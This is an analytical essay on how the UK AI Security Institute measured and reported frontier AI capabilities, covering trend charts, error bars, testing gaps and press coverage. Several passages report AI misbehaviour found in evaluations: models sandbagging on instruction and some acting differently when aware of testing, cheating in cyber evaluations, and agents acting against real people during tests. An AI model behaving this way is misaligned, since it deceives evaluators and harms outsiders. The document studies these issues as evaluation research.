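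The sample is large enough that chance would move the 33% by only about two points either way. The wording of the question is a bigger source of doubt. "Emotional support" could cover both someone who once asked for advice after an argument and someone who talks to an AI partner every night. The daily users are closer to what people mean by dependence, and there were only about 80 of them. Some people may also have been embarrassed to admit using AI this way. A single survey can't show whether AI made anyone lonelier or lonely people were more likely to turn to it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) makes the same criticism of earlier research on companion apps, and adds that some third factor could cause both the loneliness and the use of the apps.

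AISI studied the emotional effects by looking at what happened when a companion service stopped working. The Reddit forum for CharacterAI, an app for talking to invented characters, normally got about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, the number rose more than 30-fold, and many posts were negative. Large numbers of users described anxiety, restlessness, poor sleep or neglected responsibilities, which AISI compared to symptoms of withdrawal.

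Users don't choose when an outage happens, so it is fairly safe to say that the outage caused the surge in posts. It is harder to know what the surge means. AISI described the data as the activity of more than two million Reddit users, but that is the forum's total membership. The surge, at thirty times the usual rate, was about 1,000 posts an hour, or one for every 2,500 members. Members who didn't post might have been just as upset, or might not have noticed the outage. Some of the posts about withdrawal may have been jokes. People also complain in large numbers when a game or a bank's app goes down, and AISI reported no comparison with such an outage.

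Other research on such forums shows that the findings depend heavily on which posts are studied. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts about romance with AI, of which 31% concerned technical problems and only 6% described happy intimate relationships. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studied 1,506 posts from a forum for people with AI companions, of which 71% mentioned no harm and 9.5% described emotional dependence or addiction. Those percentages can't be applied to users in general, because people who join a forum about their AI partner are unusually attached to that partner, and people who left after a bad experience may not post there.

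A trial that randomly assigned people to use a companion app or not could show whether regular use causes dependence. AISI wrote that it had run several large randomised trials on people's interaction with AI, but the Trends Report's section on emotional dependence gave figures only from the survey and the forum.

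## How the reports draw trends and state their limits

AISI's studies with human participants mostly give results for a single point in time. Its claims about the speed of progress come from charts that plot many models' test scores over time. For each chart, AISI must decide which scores to show, how to mark uncertainty, what date to give each model and whether to name it. These choices can make progress look faster or slower than it was, and people who read only the summary see few of them.

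### Lines that can only rise

Many of the charts in the Trends Report have a stepped line showing the best score any model had reached by each date. A new model moves the line only if it beats the record. Tracking the best score makes sense for a security body, because an attacker would look for the best model available. An average of all models would fall whenever a company released a small, cheap one.

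The line can never fall, though, even if a company withdraws the record-holding model or makes it worse with an update. A flat stretch could mean that newer models were no better, or that AISI hadn't tested any.

It also favours lucky scores. Suppose ten models have exactly the same true ability, 50%, and a test measures each one with a standard error of 5 points. One model might score 46% and another 55%, and the line keeps only the highest. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors too high, so the line would end up near 58%. It would also creep upwards as more models arrived, although none of them was any better:

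| Equally good models tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 30 | 60% |

AISI drew on tests of more than 30 systems, but luck on this scale can't explain its main results, such as the rise from under 5% to over 40% on hour-long software tasks. Luck could explain a small final increase on a chart. It also matters less when the models' true abilities differ, because a model that is 20 points better than its rivals can set a record without it.

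The same selection affects doubling times. In its May 2026 post on cyber time horizons, AISI fitted its curve only to the most capable models at each point in time. If more companies compete near the frontier in later years, luck will inflate the later records slightly more than the early ones, making growth look slightly too fast. AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, but this wouldn't reveal the problem because all the models in the calculation were record-holders.

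### What the error bars measure

For most tests in the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at every task. It worked out the success rate on each task (0.3 for three successes in ten), and then the standard deviation of those rates, which measures how widely they are spread. Dividing that by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

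Here *s* is the standard deviation of the task success rates and *n* is the number of tasks.

In an invented test with 11 tasks, a model solves six every time, one 60% of the time and the other four never, so its average is 60%. Six of the success rates are 0.4 above the average and four are 0.6 below it, so the squared differences add up to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.4. Dividing by 10 (one less than the number of tasks, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. Dividing that by √11 gives a standard error of about 0.15, so the result is 60%, plus or minus about 15 points.

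Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The 15 points show how much the average might differ if AISI had written a different 11 tasks of the same kind. If AISI repeated the same test, only the result on the seventh task could change, and the average would typically move by about 1.4 points. Running each task a hundred times instead of ten would therefore barely shorten the error bar. AISI would need about 44 tasks to halve it.

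The bars are a poor guide to whether one model is better than another, because both models faced the same tasks. Suppose a second model solves the same six tasks, always solves the seventh and also solves one of the remaining four. It scores 73%, plus or minus 14 points, so the two bars overlap heavily even though it did at least as well on every task. Comparing the models task by task puts the improvement at 13 points, plus or minus 9. Combining the two bars as if the models had faced different tasks would give plus or minus 20. Readers can't make the task-by-task comparison for most of AISI's tests, because the charts show only averages.

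The formula also assumes that every task is independent. RepliBench, the self-replication benchmark, has 11 tasks covering only four stages of the process, with top scores of about 60%. If a model that fails one task at a given stage tends to fail the others at that stage too, the 11 tasks provide less information than 11 independent tasks would, and the error bar is too short.

Error bars also mean different things in different papers. The Trends Report's error bars usually show one standard error each way, a range that would contain the true average only about two times in three. The error bars in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with its American counterpart, are 95% confidence intervals, about twice as long for the same data. In the invented case, a 95% interval would stretch roughly 30 points each way. Someone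 who compared the two papers by eye would think the Trends Report's results were more precise than they are.

AISI used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in its May time horizons. A computer picks tasks and attempts at random from the real results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated horizons form the outer band on the chart. The band covers uncertainty about tasks and attempts but not mistakes in the human timings, which stay the same in every recalculation.

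Small sets of tasks remained a problem in the summer of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of AISI's 96 short cyber tasks so that new results could be compared with old ones. Only eight of the 70 were at expert level. By AISI's usual formula, a model that always solved four of those eight and never solved the rest would score 50%, plus or minus 19 points. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was comparable at every level of difficulty to closed models released four months earlier. At expert level, that result does not rule out quite a large difference on other expert-level tasks. When AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a higher token limit, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models.

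### The date given to each model

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) plotted each model at its first release date, even if it had tested a later version. It tested later versions of some models released before 2025, and warned that it might therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement. AISI only began testing in November 2023, while its charts go back to 2022, so it couldn't have tested the oldest models when they came out.

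Plotting an updated model's score at the original model's release date can make progress look too slow. Suppose a model solves 10% of the tasks at its release in January 2023, and an updated version solves 20% in January 2024. AISI tests the updated version but plots its score at January 2023. If the best model of July 2025 solves 50%, the chart shows a gain of 30 percentage points in 30 months, but the real gain was 40 points, from 10% to 50%.

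The opposite error occurs if the later version belongs to one of the newest models. In May 2026, AISI had results from a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that was better at attacking simulated networks than the one it had tested in April. AISI's time-horizon chart uses release dates, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If AISI plotted the newer version at the model's original release date, recent growth would look too fast, but only slightly, because the two versions were only weeks apart.

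Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company first had a capability. Inc. Russia reported that AISI's directors warned in their November 2026 letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release. A constant three-month delay would shift the trend line by three months without changing its slope. But if the delay grew from one month to four, two models finished a year apart would be released 15 months apart, and progress would look slower than it was.

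### Models without names

The charts in the Trends Report don't show which model or company produced each score. AISI says it wanted to illustrate broad trends, not compare developers, but it probably had other reasons too. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and a company that expected to come last in a government ranking might stop cooperating. Naming a model whose safeguards failed in ten minutes would also help attackers until the company fixed the problem.

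Nobody outside AISI and the companies can check the results. An outside researcher could run a public benchmark such as SWE-bench on the same models, but wouldn't know which of AISI's points to compare the scores with. Readers also can't tell whether a jump came from one company or several. This matters for forecasting because a technique that one company has kept to itself might spread slowly, while an improvement that several companies made at once probably has a common cause.

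The 2026 cyber posts are much more useful because they name the models, which lets readers look for independent evidence that they couldn't have found for "Model B". Readers could compare AISI's results for Mythos Preview with those of XBOW, a security company that had ten experts test the same model. XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. This is independent evidence that the model was a large advance on its predecessor, though it isn't a replication, because XBOW used different tests.

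Naming the models also makes cost figures meaningful. In its July post, AISI reported that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An official can use those figures to judge how many people could afford to run such a model.

AISI has a good reason to withhold a model's name while the company is still repairing its safeguards. The reason is much weaker for the capability scores of models that had been on sale for a year or more, especially since AISI had already named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in its 2024 reports with its American counterpart. AISI could have named the models after a delay and still protected its dangerous test questions.

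### Caveats in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Most of the caveats in the 2023 discussion paper are about disagreement. The UK government called the evidence for sudden abilities contested and said there were "many experts" on each side of the argument about loss of control. Readers can learn from these caveats that a claim is disputed, but not how wrong it might be. Officials could perhaps do no better without measurements of their own.

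The Trends Report is less balanced on loss of control. The AI Security Institute wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously, but left out the many others who considered it very unlikely, according to the 2023 paper. The same experts could hold both views, since people can take an unlikely disaster seriously. But someone who read only the newer report wouldn't know how much disagreement there had been.

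Most of the other caveats in the Trends Report are about measurement, but AISI also wrote in the introduction that the report "should not be read as a forecast". In the same introduction, it called it plausible that the trend would lead to artificial general intelligence "in the coming years". It gave no date or probability, but many readers will take this as a view about the future. AISI was clearer in its blog post on the findings, where it wrote that the trends were not guaranteed to continue but that people had to take seriously the possibility that they would.

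AISI put the detailed limitations in an appendix. Some may make its scores too low, such as limits on computing power and scaffolds that weren't always tailored to the tests. Others may make a model less useful in practice than in a test, including cost, delays and the difficulty of fitting it into existing systems. AISI doesn't quantify these effects in the appendix, but in the main text it gives a figure for scaffolds, the gain of nearly 10 percentage points in the cyber experiment.

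By July 2026, AISI had also measured how limits on computing power affect test results. In a study of seven benchmarks, it found that success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when it raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. About 8% of its cyber tasks needed more than ten million tokens. On a medical benchmark, tokens beyond the standard limit made no difference. AISI thought extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running the code it had written.

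The study also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises regularly with the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A fixed token limit therefore most affects the longest tasks, which determine whether a new model extends the trend. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit, so measurements of growth need to take the limit into account.

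The appendix leaves out *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, a possible problem that AISI discusses elsewhere in the report. Models can sandbag when told to, and AISI found that its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task. If models sandbagged without being told to, the capability charts would all be too low. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models saying they intended to underperform and found none, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its automatic monitor couldn't catch. The search result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but it belongs next to the capability scores, because sandbagging would lower them.

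The 2026 posts put their caveats much closer to the numbers. In May, AISI explained how to read a single time horizon, including the token limit, success rate and kind of task it applied to. It called its fitted curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It also listed questions it couldn't answer from the evidence, such as when AI would reach a particular level of ability or how well models would do against defended systems.

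The Trends Report's appendix said only that AISI might be underestimating models. In December AISI gave a stronger caveat, calling its results on the Zero Energy network "a floor, not a ceiling". "Floor" implies that the true figure can't be lower. But AISI had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations that July, and a score that includes successes obtained by cheating can be too high.

### From the charts to the press release

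The Trends Report came with an executive summary, a factsheet and a press release, and most people probably read one of these rather than the chart captions. The table traces four claims from the report's body to the press release.

| Subject | Charts and main text | Executive summary | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks | Doubling about every eight months at 50% success, as an "estimated upper bound" | Doubling roughly every eight months | Roughly doubling every eight months, for "some" tasks |
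| Expert cyber tasks | First model able to complete any task that typically needs more than 10 years' experience | First model able to complete such tasks | A model completed a task requiring "up to 10 years" |
| Novices in the laboratory | Novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help | Models can increasingly support laboratory work | AI helps non-experts do work previously "out of reach" |
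| Unprompted bad behaviour | No sign of sandbagging in over 2,700 records, but the monitor could miss it | No evidence yet of spontaneous sandbagging or self-replication | No model showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" |

The eight-month figure no longer came with its success rate, the words "upper bound", or any mention that it rested on experts' estimates of task length. An official who planned around it would have prepared too slowly, since AISI's own estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026.

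The executive summary also opens with a looser version of the claim, that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The chart shows the length of tasks doubling, which is different. A model that succeeds at half of a set of tasks can double its success rate only once. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology was more careful in its press release than AISI was in this opening, because it referred to the duration of cyber tasks.

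The change in the expert claim is probably a slip, but it reverses the meaning. A task that requires up to ten years' experience could be at apprentice or practitioner level under the definitions in AISI's glossary. Only the label "expert level" in the same sentence shows what the department meant. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* repeated the mistake.

AISI made a similar mistake when it defined apprentice level as under one year of experience in the executive summary but one to three years in the glossary. In the main text, it wrote that models two years earlier could barely complete tasks requiring one year of experience. The glossary is probably right, since AISI used roughly one to three years again in July 2026. The shorter figure makes the progress from apprentice to expert tasks look larger, because models seem to have started from a lower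 level.

The press release stated the laboratory claim more strongly. To show that the work was previously out of reach, AISI would have needed a comparison with novices who had no AI, but it published none for practical work. The independent trial described earlier included one, and about as many people finished the three main tasks without AI as with it.

The statement about behaviour also became broader. AISI had looked for specific behaviours, such as models trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities, but "harmful" behaviour could also include answering dangerous questions, which every model AISI tested did after a jailbreak. The department may have meant harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for, but a reader could take the sentence to mean that the models were safe.

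The department kept some of the report's caveats in its press release. It wrote that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks, and twice pointed out that the results came from controlled tests. This is a fair summary of the report's limits, and more prominent than is usual in a press release.

The UK government factsheet gives no results or limitations. In it, officials promised a clear picture of what frontier AI systems "can and cannot currently do". AISI's tests show only what systems can do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with more tokens or a better scaffold.

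### Gaps in testing

A trend chart also depends on AISI being able to test the models that matter, which became less certain in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer, though the restrictions were temporary.

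Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. This had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and the companies had not confirmed the report when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

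On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cited a Telegraph report that the White House had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied for access. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan didn't list all the models being tested, so his announcement doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

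During the same period, AISI chose to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people and organisations. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI had originally given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. With less access, the same model might score lower, so results from before and after the pause aren't strictly comparable. Retesting an older model under the new conditions would show how much difference they make.

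A gap in testing distorts a trend until AISI fills it. Suppose the best models released in June, September and December score 40%, 50% and 60%, and AISI can't test the September model. AISI's trend line stays flat at 40% for six months and then jumps by 20 points, which could look like a stall followed by a breakthrough. If AISI tests the September model the following January, it can plot the result at the September release date and correct the line. But the government will still have missed the warning that testing before release is supposed to provide.

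A permanent gap distorts a trend more, especially if the missing model was exceptional. Suppose the longest task that models can complete takes an hour at the start of a year, two hours after four months and four hours after eight, a doubling time of four months. At the end of the year, a company finishes a model that can complete 16-hour tasks but doesn't let AISI test it. Including that model would show four doublings in 12 months, or one every three months, but the published estimate stays at four months. This kind of gap is quite likely, because governments and companies have the strongest reasons to restrict the models with the most dangerous skills.

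AISI's latest cyber results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), cover three models, all from OpenAI. The institute wrote only that it expected to test other companies' models in the future. Mythos 5.1 came out two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and might also be able to solve Zero Energy. Until AISI tests it, the chart can show when an OpenAI model reached this level, but not whether another company's model did so first. AISI could mark untested models on its charts with a symbol at their release dates, much as it used dotted lines for closed models that no open model had matched.

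## How the papers were received and used

Rishi Sunak presented the 2023 discussion paper to the public in a speech that mentioned none of its charts or test results. The debate that followed was mostly about which risks the government should worry about, and few people asked whether exam scores or scaling curves were good evidence. Journalists and ministers could quote more numbers from AISI's later reports, but could also misread them in more ways.

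### What Sunak and the press took from the 2023 paper

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called the paper and its annexes "our analysis" and said they provided "a stark warning". The cover of Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), has the words "not a statement of government policy" in capitals. Sunak didn't mention this, so most listeners probably thought the papers gave the government's official view.

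Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists and criminals. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", but he told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. That was a fair account of the disagreement. He covered the evidence on capabilities less well, reducing it to a remark that each new wave of AI would have better chips and more computing power. He left out the government's doubts about how long that growth would last and which abilities it would bring.

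Sunak presented a new AI Safety Institute as part of his response to these dangers. The papers helped him justify the institute, but they can't have been its main cause, since the government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. He said this was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. Nicole Wheeler, a microbiologist and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, objected to judging safety by spending and thought the EU was doing more through regulation. Her comments appear in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of responses for journalists from the Science Media Centre.

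Sunak also used uncertainty about AI as an argument against early regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), arguing that researchers already knew a great deal about AI's social and ethical risks. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought the difficulty of getting regulation right was a reason to start sooner. Uncertainty alone doesn't settle the matter, because a government that can't predict the next model might pass a bad law or have no law when it needs one.

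Sunak was wrong to say that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. Wheeler pointed out that companies hired outside testers, and Mike Cook of King's College London said that many public organisations and research laboratories did such work. The government's own paper cited tests by one outside team, ARC Evals.

LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with Sunak saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was quoting a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts, not the government's papers. Sara Hooker, who had commented on the discussion paper before publication, did not sign the statement. She objected that it was short enough to recite in full during a panel discussion, according to The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on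 AI risk*.

Stickings (2023) opened *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers* with a sentence that listed weapons, terrorism, child abuse and out-of-control machines, but did not mention there that Sunak considered the last of these much less likely than the others.

Landi's (2023) explainer, *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, gave a fuller account. It covered jobs and the possible benefits of AI, and quoted both the statement that nobody could rule out an existential threat and the caveat that many experts thought one unlikely. Technology's Legal Edge (2023), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, reported the weaknesses of current models, such as invented facts and poor performance on long tasks. But it overstated the government's position when it said that AI was "rapidly developing means of acting outside of the oversight of humans". The government had described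 agents as unreliable and the risk as a future one that was hotly disputed. Neither article gave a benchmark score.

Sunak wrote in an article published by NDTV (2023) that he had released the analysis to help the world have "a more informed and open conversation". In the discussion that followed, the public heard more about the risks but learned little about how anyone had measured AI's capabilities.

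### First impressions from experts

The Science Media Centre collected comments from more than 20 people on the day of the speech. Only about half mentioned the government's papers, which were long, and none had had much time to read them. The comments are therefore better evidence of what experts thought about the government's priorities than of the quality of the papers.

Several commentators thought the discussion paper was a sound introduction. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called it "a good summary of the state of AI". Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought the reports brought together research on language models, their risks and possible futures well. Wheeler wrote that the risks in the paper were "not over-hyped" and that governments couldn't wait for evidence of harm before acting. Two of the three had connections to the work, which made their support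 less independent. Liakata declared that the Government Office for Science had consulted her, and the government had cited a report on AI and biological attacks that Wheeler had helped to write.

Wheeler also disagreed with the government, whose definition of frontier AI left out specialised biology models. She thought these models were then more dangerous than frontier models, though she expected this to change as general models learned to combine text, images and biological data. Kieran Zucker, a health data scientist at the University of Leeds, made a similar objection about AI in general. He argued that most of the risks applied equally to narrower systems and that companies were already selling such systems.

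Others thought the evidence was too thin. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor at Oxford, said that extrapolation often gave results "no better than random", and doubted that much could be gained from thinking about long-term risks without data. He wanted researchers to study existing dangers first, such as the mistakes of driverless taxis in San Francisco. His doubt is reasonable for human extinction, where there is no past trend to extend, but it was too sweeping for capabilities, because the government's most successful forecasts were those that continued a trend.

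Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, whose research the government had cited in the paper, had a more specific objection. His team argued that language models don't acquire new reasoning abilities as they grow. They attributed apparent new abilities to *in-context learning*, in which a model works out how to do a task from a few examples in the request, combined with memory and skill with language. If so, users control what the model does, and larger models are unlikely to produce reasoning that nobody asked for. He concluded that people could deploy these models "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities".

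That conclusion doesn't follow for misuse. A model that does exactly what its user wants eases the worry that AI will act on its own, but a criminal can still use it to do harm. Tayyar Madabushi did accept that misuse such as fraud and fake news needed attention. AISI's later cyber tests also show that models have gained hazardous abilities, whatever the mechanism. His claim about size has held up better than his conclusion about safety, because developers changed much more than size after 2023, including by training models to work through problems step by step.

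In the paper, the government reported that experts disagreed about whether frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Even specialists could easily miss that the risk was presented as disputed. Stuart Armstrong, whose company Aligned AI works on making models follow human intentions, wrote that the government had made "the bold claim" that this might happen, then described his company's progress on the problem.

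Some commenters were more concerned about omissions. Mittelstadt called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight", and Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield wanted more about education. An international successor to the paper covered the environment, copyright and privacy, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

### Speculative dangers and present harms

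A larger group of critics thought the government was giving too much attention to disasters that might never happen. Cook said that talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction served to "distract us from the AI risks that are happening right now", and that private companies had clearly influenced the government's message. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that the summit had left out most people's concerns, including digital skills and how people work with AI.

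Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that more than 100 organisations and individuals made the same complaint in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the Trades Union Congress and American and European trade union federations. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on speculative dangers from systems built by the companies seeking to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were workers fired by an algorithm, people treated unfairly on loans because of their postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

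The letter quotes the statement that AI will "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another", words the UK government used in the first sentence of the discussion paper. The signatories used this claim to criticise the government, because a change on that scale would affect workers and communities who had little say at Bletchley.

But the letter is about the summit, and its criticism applies less to the paper. The paper and its annexes also cover job losses, disinformation, bias and fraud. Mittelstadt was "relieved" to find more about known, near-term risks than he had expected. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton saw the speech and report as a sign that official thinking was moving from existential risks to misuse, though he thought the report focused too much on language models.

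The better criticism of the paper is that its definition of frontier AI excluded many of the systems the signatories were worried about. An algorithm that screens loan applications or predicts crime usually doesn't need to be a general-purpose model, so better evidence about frontier models would not have satisfied the signatories. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had already made this point when the government set out the summit's scope. It warned that the focus on frontier AI risked missing "many other important AI harms, challenges and solutions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Tech Monitor reported that the institute also argued that models already in use could cause significant harm.

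In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), following an inquiry that compared likely developments over the next three years with the government's plans for regulation. The committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted ministers to deal with near-term security and social risks, but also to do more to promote the technology, so that Britain wouldn't depend on foreign companies for it. Antoniou's *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (2024) also listed support for innovation among the committee's priorities.

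The signatories of the open letter and the Lords committee therefore agreed that the government's focus was too narrow, but disagreed in part about what it was missing. Both also worried about the power of large companies. The committee described a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to regulate them to suit themselves. The committee was criticising the government's whole approach to AI, of which the discussion paper was one part.

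### How the summit used the paper

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the paper a modest role, calling it "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks. It reports that the roughly 150 participants regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. They disagreed about which risks should come first, and noted that governments could deal with frontier risks and existing harms at the same time.

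The agreement on those three dangers is limited evidence of participants' own priorities, because the organisers gave each danger its own roundtable on the first day. If they had given sessions to employment, surveillance and copyright, participants might well have found those pressing too.

The discussion paper's influence is easiest to trace in one of the roundtable summaries that the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summary states that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that badly controlled frontier AI could pose an existential threat, in a sentence that matches the paper almost word for word. But it omits the paper's caveat that many experts thought this unlikely and instead calls the question "an active discussion among AI researchers", which makes opinion sound more evenly divided.

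The same summary reports that current models posed no existential risk, and then suggests that governments might consider restrictions on some kinds of frontier development, or even a pause. This went well beyond Sunak's position a week earlier, when he had argued against rushing to regulate. (The government published the summaries as host of the summit and not as its own policy.)

Participants in another roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, described the social risks of known frontier systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They were making the open letter's argument in the language the summit used for extinction risks, which shows that critics of the agenda had some influence at the summit.

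A week after the summit, ministers gave the paper more credit than the chair's summary had. The summary listed the paper and the participants' conclusions one after the other, without claiming that one had led to the other. According to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), attendees had learned about the urgency of the main risks "informed by" the paper and by demonstrations from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers gave no example of anyone who changed their mind because of the paper, and they didn't separate its effect from that of the demonstrations.

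### The agreement on an international report

The most lasting result connected with the paper was an agreement to produce an international version of it. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak proposed a "State of AI Science" report by a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On 2 November he announced that the countries attending the summit had agreed, and that Yoshua Bengio, a reviewer of the discussion paper, would chair the work (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

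The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms for a report that would summarise existing research on frontier AI, without producing new material or recommending policy. The UK government listed 29 countries and the European Union as represented, including China and the United States.

The report used the same method and covered the same subject as the discussion paper, but involved other governments. There is little evidence, though, that the paper caused the agreement. Sunak proposed the report in the speech that presented the paper, so he can't have been responding to its reception, and the government's statement on the agreement doesn't mention the paper. It is safer to describe the paper as a first attempt at something the government already wanted to do with others. The chair's summary supports this reading, since it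 lists both documents under the same objective of a shared understanding of the risks.

The international version dealt with one weakness of the original, which was that readers in other countries had little reason to trust it. British officials had written it and were free to ignore the comments of its eight expert reviewers. For the new report, every country could nominate experts to an advisory panel. Arvind Narayanan, another of the original reviewers, also contributed. Ali puts the number of contributors at 100, from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

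Ministers planned to use the international report much as they had used the first paper. When the interim version came out in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, said it would play "a substantial role" in the discussions at the Seoul summit, according to Computer Weekly. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credits Bletchley with making the science of frontier risks more rigorous by setting up the panel.

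One academic argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the summit's narrow definition of safety meant a decade of research on ways to deal with the harms of existing AI systems was "effectively being ignored". The agreement made that problem slightly worse because it committed the new report to the same narrow subject. But CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* judged the summit a substantive contribution to international governance, even though the summit had brought long-term risks to the front of the debate.

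### What coverage did with the Trends Report

The AI Security Institute wrote the Trends Report partly for the public, and this time journalists had striking figures to report. Their mistakes overstated the evidence of AI's dangers in some cases and understated it in others.

Transformer's phrase "almost five times more likely" probably exaggerated how much AI had helped novices write protocols. But Transformer also described jailbreaking as getting harder, which made safeguards look better than AISI's evidence could show, and Computer Weekly's error about years of experience made the best models sound less skilled than they were.

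More careful reporting could have prevented the last two mistakes, since the necessary information was in the report, but only part of the first, because nobody outside AISI could work out the correct figure.

At Bletchley, Schaake's roundtable asked for evaluations that were continuous, covered whole workflows instead of fixed sets of questions, included social effects and took account of how people use AI in practice. AISI has done well on continuous testing and whole workflows, with two years of repeated tests and simulated attacks of many steps. Its studies of persuasion and companionship cover some of the social effects. It has made the least progress on real-world use, since most of its results come from controlled tests.

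Another Bletchley roundtable, chaired by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, concluded that companies should have to prove their models safe, with scientists designing the tests. AISI's results can't provide that proof, because a model can score low and still be unsafe. The charts also compare models with experts and with earlier models, but they don't show which score would be too high, which a regulator would need to know.

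The charts don't name developers, which further limits the report's value for regulation. AISI's wish not to compare developers is acceptable in a report for the public, but a parliamentary committee deciding whether companies need stricter rules would want to know whether one company or all of them had weak safeguards.

### Government use of the 2026 reports

AISI's work has preceded many government decisions, but that doesn't show it caused them. The best evidence that it did is a minister or agency citing a particular result or document.

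Prime Minister Andy Burnham's use of the November 2026 letter passes that test. By having it published and reading from it to a parliamentary committee, he gave the directors' warning and the company figures behind it a much larger audience.

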